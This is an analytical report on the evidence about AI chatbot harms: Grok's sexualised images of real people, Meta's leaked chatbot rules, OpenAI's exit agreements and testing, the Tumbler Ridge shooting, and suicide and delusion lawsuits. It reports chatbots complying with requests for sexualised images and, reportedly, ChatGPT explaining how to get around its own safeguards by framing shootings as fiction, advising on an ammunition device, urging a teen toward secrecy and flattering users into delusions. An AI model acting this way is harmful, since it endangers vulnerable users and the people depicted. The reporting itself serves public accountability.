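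Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An AI model read each conversation and compared the images before and after. It flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A member of the team reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available pictures. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

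The human review changed the result a great deal, since the model's count alone would have given a rate of 5.3%. CCDH's figure is not necessarily inflated to the same degree, because the two teams used different tools and asked different questions, and swimwear is much easier to recognise than an explicit request for a sexualised picture of a real person. Even the Delft figure depends on one reviewer's judgement, and the researchers could only infer consent from how users described the person in the picture.

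The 65% and 3% figures for sexualised images in Grok's output are not comparable, because the Delft team used a much narrower definition. The team also had no data from before the restrictions, so it could not tell whether the problem had shrunk. The *Times* reported that X's first limits significantly reduced the number of images, but the Delft study shows that the abuse continued afterwards, on most days at a rate in the low single digits.

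The study also adds details that the January counts lacked. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. If men made up the other 19% in January too, they would account for about 570,000 of CCDH's three million images, nearly half of the gap between CCDH and the *Times*. Of the 839 people who made the confirmed requests, the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases, so X could have reduced the total noticeably by suspending those nine accounts.

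### How the estimate hardened

In the statement LexisNexis quotes, CCDH called three million an approximate estimate and wrote that 23,000 of the images "appear to depict children". Others dropped most of these qualifications when they repeated the finding.

Within hours of CCDH's announcement, MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) had changed the description of the images to "deepfakes", although a deepfake normally depicts a real person. The next day, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a summary written by an AI system for the organisation's database of AI incidents, described all three million as non-consensual. About a week after the announcement, The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that Grok had created "child sexual abuse material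 every 41 seconds".

Specialists did this too. Fontana and colleagues were careful about consent in their own data, but wrote that CCDH had estimated "millions of sexualized images of real people". By 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) had dropped the figure's uncertainty altogether, writing in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users had generated and spread "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material.

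That last version contains two changes. "Child sexual abuse material" is a legal category whose boundaries differ between countries. Some of the 101 images may well fall within it, but CCDH had sorted them under its own definition, which included swimwear. Ofcom and the European Commission were more cautious, writing only that such images "may amount to" offences or abuse material.

"At least" presents the middle of a range as its lowest point. The change probably began when the *Times* rounded 23,338 to "more than 23,000", which accurately describes CCDH's estimate but is easy to read as a minimum. The true number could be 19,000 or 28,000, so the retelling doesn't necessarily exaggerate the harm, but it does overstate how certain the estimate was.

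The hardening was not universal. When Baltimore sued Musk's companies in March 2026, it still called the three million an estimate.

### How officials used the numbers

Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, a day after the estimates came out, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). The North Carolina Department of Justice quoted the *Times* figures when it announced the letter. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) used the older figure of 6,700 images an hour. That many offices could hardly have agreed on a letter overnight, so the new numbers probably strengthened the announcement rather than prompted the letter.

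The House Judiciary Committee's record for 4 February includes the full text of the *Times* article. Its inclusion made the estimate easy for members to cite but did not oblige anyone to act on it.

### Gaps in British law

The scope of the Online Safety Act soon limited Ofcom's investigation. The act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. X has duties under the act when Grok posts a sexualised image there, because other users can see it. But the act generally doesn't apply if somebody makes the same image in Grok's own app and nobody else can see it there. If the image is pornographic, the provider has to check users' ages but has no duty under the act to prevent the image from being made.

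In its update of 3 February, Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day. On 6 February, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, became a crime in itself. This closed part of the legal gap by covering people who request the images, but it gave Ofcom no new power over the company that supplies the tool.

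Ofcom was still gathering evidence about X at that point, and warned that such investigations typically take months.

### The European case and the ban

The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, four days after the estimates were published. The timing suggests a link, although the Commission had been asking X about Grok since September 2025, according to IT-Online. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* reported that the Commission had also already ordered the company to preserve data.

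Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services, and report to the Commission before adding a feature that could seriously change those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok before the scandal, and added that the risks "seem to have materialised".

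The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle argues that X's own filings show its failure. None of the three annual risk reports it had filed assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Her argument doesn't depend on the figure of 23,000, because a company that fails to assess a risk it was obliged to assess has broken the rule however many images follow.

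The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, the ban covers lifelike pictures and recordings that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in a sexually explicit act, without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. General-purpose tools may stay on the market only if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

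CCDH's figure of three million is a poor estimate of how many images this ban would have stopped. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini met CCDH's definition but probably doesn't meet the law's. The law also depends on whether the person is identifiable and whether they consented, and CCDH checked neither.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced its existing one.

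### The American lawsuits

In the United States, the main legal challenge has come through consumer protection law. The City of Baltimore (2026) argued in its complaint that X's rules against non-consensual sexual content were "deceptive misrepresentations" because Grok's own output broke them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned the business, had put its legal risks from Grok at the equivalent of more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

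Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November 2026, six days after Oregon sued OpenAI. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states allege the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful, a claim it could win even if every public statement had been accurate. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon up to $25,000.

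Those sums can't be multiplied by three million, because Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a violation, and the companies made far fewer statements than Grok made images. CCDH, which Musk sued in 2023 over an earlier study of X, has said that Virginia is using its research. But the number of images may matter more for showing how serious the harm was than for setting the penalty.

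X's safety team replied on the day of the suits that both services ban sexual material showing children and explicit pictures of real people without their consent. The team blamed users for deliberately evading the safeguards, and said the company had since strengthened them and was working with law enforcement. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged instead that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature" and that the companies had removed standard safeguards to attract users.

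To decide between these accounts, a court would need to know what users typed. If most of the January images came from plain requests such as "Put her in a bikini", users had few safeguards to get around. If most came from coded wording, the company has a better defence. CCDH and the *Times* classified the images, not the prompts, so neither estimate can settle the question. The public requests on X and the company's own records could.

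## Leaked documents and insider accounts

Outside testers can record what a chatbot does, but they cannot tell whether the company knew about a problem, allowed it or chose to tolerate it. The evidence of this is in internal rules, messages and staff memories, and it usually becomes public only when an insider talks to a reporter or a court orders the company to hand it over. It can change what a test result means, because a chatbot that flirts with a child may be malfunctioning or following its maker's rules. What a company knew also matters in law. Oregon alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it knew otherwise, and tests with invented teenagers cannot establish what OpenAI knew.

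One weakness of leaks is that readers see only what an insider chose to pass on and a reporter then chose to print, often without knowing who the source was or what they wanted.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The Meta rulebook that Reuters disclosed in August 2025, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot answers Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries Reuters' account of it. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

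Besides romantic conversations with children, the rules allowed chatbots to:

- praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as a masterpiece
- write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people
- invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family, as long as they added that the claim was untrue
- make pictures of someone punching or kicking an adult, even an elderly one

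The rules also barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and required them to refuse requests for naked pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a topless picture of her, the chatbot could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

These limits make it hard to accept Meta's claim that the passages about children were simply erroneous. Whoever wrote the rules had considered how a chatbot should talk about a child's body and had given examples of both acceptable and unacceptable sentences, which suggests a deliberate decision. Senior staff may still have approved such a long document without reading every example, in which case the mistake was in the approval. Only the drafts and approval records could settle which explanation is right.

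Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. If the policies did prohibit it, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, and outsiders do not know which guided the people training the chatbots. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about. It also declined to release the revised document, so outsiders could not check the deletions.

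The rules also show only what Meta allowed its chatbots to say, not how they behaved, and Meta wrote in them that the permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Willison (2025), a software developer, considered such documents some of the best evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies would publish more of them. Somebody had to talk to Meta's chatbots to find out how they actually behaved, and a reporter had already done so.

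### How officials used the Meta reporting

In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published Jeff Horwitz's investigation of Meta's chatbots. In one test conversation, a chatbot using the voice of the wrestler John Cena took part in a sexual scenario with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Horwitz also had evidence from inside Meta that employees had warned that its decision to loosen limits on romantic role-play would give children access to sexual chatbots. One employee had objected to testing such abilities on young people whose brains were still developing. Meta dismissed the test conversations as contrived.

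A month later, the attorneys general of 28 states wrote to Meta. Their letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), has 26 footnotes, of which 22 cite Horwitz's article and two cite another story in the *Journal*. The states reported no tests of their own. They asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic role-play and whether users under 18 could still access it, and gave the company until 10 June to answer.

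The leaked rulebook showed that Meta had permitted romantic conversations with children, so the company could no longer blame the *Journal*'s results entirely on the reporters' prompts. But Senator Hawley's demand for every draft was the most useful part of his letter, because only an older version could show whether Meta had loosened its rules. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he also asked for Meta's incident logs, its known gaps in enforcement, and everything it had prepared for senior leaders about these risks.

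Horwitz had moved to Reuters by then and wrote the August story as well. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so the case against the company doesn't depend on his word alone, but officials were relying on the passages he chose from more than 200 pages. Ten senators, including Hawley, cited two of his Reuters articles in the letter published by Senator Schatz's office, and complained that they could not tell what Meta's revisions covered. Three weeks after the leak, Markey was still quoting the rulebook from Reuters and asking Meta for a copy. Meta had removed the passages on children before the story appeared, though Markey wrote that it had left the rules alone until the report made them public.

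By late August, Meta had also announced stricter training to keep its chatbots from discussing self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content with teenagers. The announcement followed criticism from both parties and a letter from 44 state attorneys general, according to *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel answers, began a wider inquiry into chatbots and children.

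Hawley's investigation has produced less, at least in public. At a hearing he held in September 2025, three parents testified about what chatbots had done to their children. Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify. Two days after the hearing, Hawley also asked Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap for documents, and gave them and Meta until 17 October to respond (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). According to BABL AI, Meta handed over some materials. By late 2026 the subcommittee had apparently published neither those materials nor any findings. The public still doesn't know who approved the passages or how long they were in force, which Hawley had promised to find out.

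### OpenAI's exit agreements

Reporters can obtain such documents only if insiders take a risk. For years, OpenAI had made speaking out riskier for the people who knew the company best.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published a report by Kelsey Piper on the papers that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. The papers included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and barred anyone who signed from revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. For some, it was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

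Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. A few days later, Vox published documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. In termination letters, the company gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The founding papers of the entity that held the equity gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it or block its sale. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023.

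His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. But the papers showed that the threat was part of how OpenAI had set up its equity, not just a line in one template.

The gap between rules and behaviour weakens the Meta leak as evidence, but it matters much less for OpenAI's equity clause. OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's equity. A threat like this works without anyone carrying it out, so the clause could still have kept former employees from giving warnings, though nobody can count how many.

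Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. Few leaks lead to such a fast and nearly complete reversal. This problem was easy to fix, since OpenAI could do it by letter without changing a product or giving up revenue. Its current employees also had good reason to object, because they would face the same terms when they left.

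In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. California later included a narrower protection in its law on frontier developers, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, employees who work on serious safety risks may report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Developers may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

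The law defines catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it does not protect employees who go to the press. It would probably not have protected whoever gave Reuters the Meta rulebook. The EU's general whistleblower protections, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, do cover public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

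### Reports of shortened safety testing

Many insiders give reporters an account without any documents. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing its new models for dangerous abilities. Eight people familiar with the process told the reporter, Cristina Criddle, that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had previously taken months, and that some testers would have less than a week with o3, which was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

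OpenAI disputed the implication. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released.

Readers could not judge the eight sources. An unnamed tester may have good reasons for alarm, or may be upset about losing an argument over the schedule. Within days, however, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provided a partial check. It published its own assessment of o3 and wrote, under its own name, that it had done the work in "a relatively short time". *The Washington Post* had also reported, in July 2024, that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. The company denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its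 teams.

The claim about testing time is therefore fairly solid, but the more important claim, that the models were less safe as a result, is less so. Automated tests can cover in a day what people once did by hand in weeks, but they may miss the kind of ability that emerged two months into the work on GPT-4. OpenAI could check its defence by continuing to test a model for two months after release and publishing anything the short test missed.

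### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and finally herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026).

About ten days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had come across her the previous June. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal*'s report, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that the company had since confirmed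 that it banned the account and made no referral.

The police already knew some of this. OpenAI had begun contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the attack, as Mother Jones (2026) noted, citing the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The *Journal* told the public, and it also reported that OpenAI's staff had disagreed, which the company had little reason to volunteer.

Later accounts differ on who decided against a referral. The Decoder reported that management did, while Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen employees debated the matter and made the decision themselves. The difference would matter in court, because executives who overrule their own experts are easier to blame than experts who get a hard decision wrong.

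### Why OpenAI did not call the police

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. In the statement quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the threshold was a "credible or imminent plan". The difference matters because a believable plan for an attack eight months away would meet only the second threshold. The stricter wording is probably closer to OpenAI's practice, because the policy summary it posted in August 2025 also required an imminent threat.

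The company's other two reasons were that it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and that it wanted to avoid the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Threat assessment experts take the second concern seriously. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police sometimes mishandle the reports they get. He also thought AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

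The reviewers did not know how the case would end, as readers now do. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts for similar conversations and one of the users later attacks somebody. Reporting all of them would have been right in that one case, but would also have sent the police to 999 other people. The real proportion may be far better or far worse, and only OpenAI has the records to work it out. Solomon asked for something close to that calculation in March, when he told Altman to recheck every message the company had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

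It is also uncertain what the police would have done. They had been to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. They had also once taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to act, or they might have treated it as just another warning.

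### Canada's response and the new referral rules

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February and were disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation. In a letter two days later, O'Leary committed OpenAI to setting up a direct contact with Canadian police, getting better at spotting banned users who open new accounts, and reviewing the thresholds of its automated systems. OpenAI made the promise about new accounts because Van Rootselaar had opened a second one after her ban, and the company found it only after the police had released her name.

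O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current rules. The company had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before reviewers could treat the danger as real. But she wrote that this work began several months before the letter, so the *Journal*'s story cannot have caused all of it. The direct police contact is easier to attribute to public pressure, because the ministers had asked for it.

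These were voluntary changes to a company's own policy. On the day of the ministers' meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to bring chatbots under its planned online harms law in a memo, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, that opened with the revelation about OpenAI. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, pointed out that restricting young people's access to chatbots, another idea under discussion, would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

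OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Bot Mutiny reported. The number is hard to interpret without an earlier figure for comparison or any record of what police found when they followed up. More referrals could mean the company now catches more dangerous people, or that it passes on weaker cases to protect itself.

OpenAI also cannot make referrals about users it does not monitor. A source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that business accounts are often a "total blind spot", because AI companies sell them with a promise to rarely look at customers' conversations. Another source described half a dozen recent threat cases to the magazine, most of which involved possible violence at work.

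### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March. The families of seven victims sued the company and Altman in California in April. That month, Altman also apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the police. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed suits on 2 September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

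The September complaints go well beyond what OpenAI has confirmed. The plaintiffs' central allegation, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, is that OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended calling the RCMP, but the public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

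One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks it is true but does not know it first-hand. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than the *Journal*'s account of a staff debate, whose outcome OpenAI has confirmed. Internal messages from June 2025 would probably settle the question.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This argument clearly raises the hindsight problem, although the province needs to persuade a court only that a call would probably have made the difference. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat logs (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims so that the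 matter could go to trial in British Columbia. It argued that the case concerned the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that most of the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Sharma answered that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

Some of the logs then reached the press. Mother Jones published two articles in the autumn. In the first, it reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. In the second, which relied on several unnamed sources, it reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. The original complaint was that OpenAI had noticed a dangerous user and told nobody. If the quotations are accurate,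 its product also helped her. But the sources chose which exchanges to reveal, and readers could not see how often ChatGPT had refused. The magazine's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed in its April article on the case.

The leaks also weakened OpenAI's request that the court keep all of the logs secret, an effect the sources may not have planned. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the request on 3 December, partly because press coverage had already made many of the conversations public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her reasons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and provincial privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley also declined to black out possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's answers to a user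 who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

She set the release for 8 December and allowed the parties to withhold only conversations about weapons and explosives. The public will then be able to compare much of Mother Jones' reporting with the original logs, although the exchange about the ammunition device may stay sealed. The logs contain only what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, so they will not show who at OpenAI decided against calling the police.

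## Individual cases: families, court files and reporters' collections

The people suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge needed a judge to release the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but when a teenager dies, the parents may find the conversations themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find one in text messages or social media, but found long ChatGPT conversations about suicide, family troubles, girls and the novels Adam was reading. Kashmir Hill, who covered the case for *The New York Times*, described the discovery in The Verge's podcast interview *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025).

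A child's private chatbot log usually becomes public when the family's lawyers quote it in a complaint and reporters who have interviewed the family write about it. In the Raine case, both happened on 26 August 2025. A real log is better evidence of how a chatbot treated an actual child than a test with simulated users. But lawyers choose the passages that help their client, and even a complete log cannot show what the child would have done without the chatbot.

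Families also have to interpret what they find. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). He believes the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The count shows what they discussed, but not whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to it, or how it affected Mathias.

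### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI and increasingly isolated. Fortune (2026) reported that the chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones* and that some of their conversations were sexualised. Garcia sued that October, and the defendants included Google and Character.AI's two founders.

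The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 she declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the defendants had settled four other cases. The defendants did not disclose the terms or admit liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

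Garcia's case produced an early ruling on free speech, but it settled without a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. The settlement is weak evidence on that question, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Raine signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that he began discussing suicide with it in March 2025. ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information he could use to harm himself. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and defective design, among other claims.

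OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reported. The company argued that:

- he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT
- he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service
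- he had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help ignored him
- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times
- he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Most of this could be true without contradicting the complaint. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but they made him the kind of user its safeguards were meant to protect. The 100 referrals come from the same log as the parents' quotations, and a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and secrecy in another. Breaking the terms of use has no bearing on why he died, though it might limit what OpenAI owes his parents.

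After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Outsiders can test that claim without establishing what happened to Raine, so it is more useful to them than the messages either side selected.

His parents' suit is now part of a much larger group. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families' cases were still going on at the start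 of December.

### How reporters collected cases of delusion

Hill's first cases of delusion came from strangers who began emailing her in March 2025 about grand discoveries they had made with ChatGPT. Many explained that the chatbot had told them to contact her, and The Decoder reported that it had recommended her as "empathetic" and "grounded". Hill replied, interviewed people and read transcripts. The beliefs varied, but ChatGPT had typically told people that they had found something extraordinary and should alert the world.

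Altman and other OpenAI leaders received similar emails the same month, so Hill was not the only recipient. But Hill's sample favoured people whose chatbot suggested going to the press and who were well enough to write an email. Anyone whose delusion involved keeping a secret would be less likely to appear in it.

By November 2025 the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not explain how the newspaper had found each case, or say how many of the cases had chat logs or medical records that it had seen. They were much clearer about their evidence from inside OpenAI, for which the *Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

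Hill was surprised that many of the people she interviewed seemed stable and had no earlier mental illness that she knew of. That is worth investigating, but an interview cannot rule out an earlier illness that someone has forgotten, concealed or never had diagnosed.

Other newsrooms and some clinicians also collected cases. The clinicians' figures come from *Times* reporting summarised in *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

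| Who collected the cases | Where they came from | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Not fully explained, but Hill's early cases came from emails | Nearly 50 |
| Bloomberg Businessweek | Two months of interviews with users and relatives | Nearly 20 people |
| A psychologist at Vanderbilt | Her own patients over one year | 7 |
| A forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis | People she evaluated for violent felony charges | 2 of about 30 |

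The Bloomberg figure comes from Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*, a description of the reporting for a prize. *The Wall Street Journal* collected ChatGPT conversations that were publicly available online. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* treats the similarities among these conversations as proof that the cases are not isolated. Similar replies to many unconnected users suggest a common cause in the chatbot, but they do not show how often it replies that way, because people who put their chats online are not typical users.

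The *Journal*'s coverage also helped it find more cases. A reader's tip led it to Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its coverage of Soelberg brought another tip, about a man who had died after conversations with Google's Gemini. A rise in known cases may therefore reflect more publicity as well as more harm.

The collections overlap, so adding the lawsuits to the newspapers' cases would count some people twice. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists suits by Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin among the coordinated cases. The *Times* had already described the mathematical delusions of Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, and the *Journal* had profiled Irwin, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a scientific breakthrough.

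### Why large totals do not show a raised risk

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates, based on a sample of conversations. In a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others.

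Those totals are far larger than the *Times*' 50 cases, but much less certain than they look. Classification errors matter most for rare categories, as they did for Grok's images. If OpenAI wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 as psychotic or manic, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. It could also have missed people whose messages gave no sign of their illness. And OpenAI drew the sample after it had released GPT-5, whereas Hill's cases mostly involved the older and more flattering GPT-4o, so the estimates can't show how common such crises were when most of the known cases began.

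Becker's Behavioral Health reported the weekly figure of 0.07% as a monthly one. If different people were affected each week, the monthly total could be several times higher than the weekly total.

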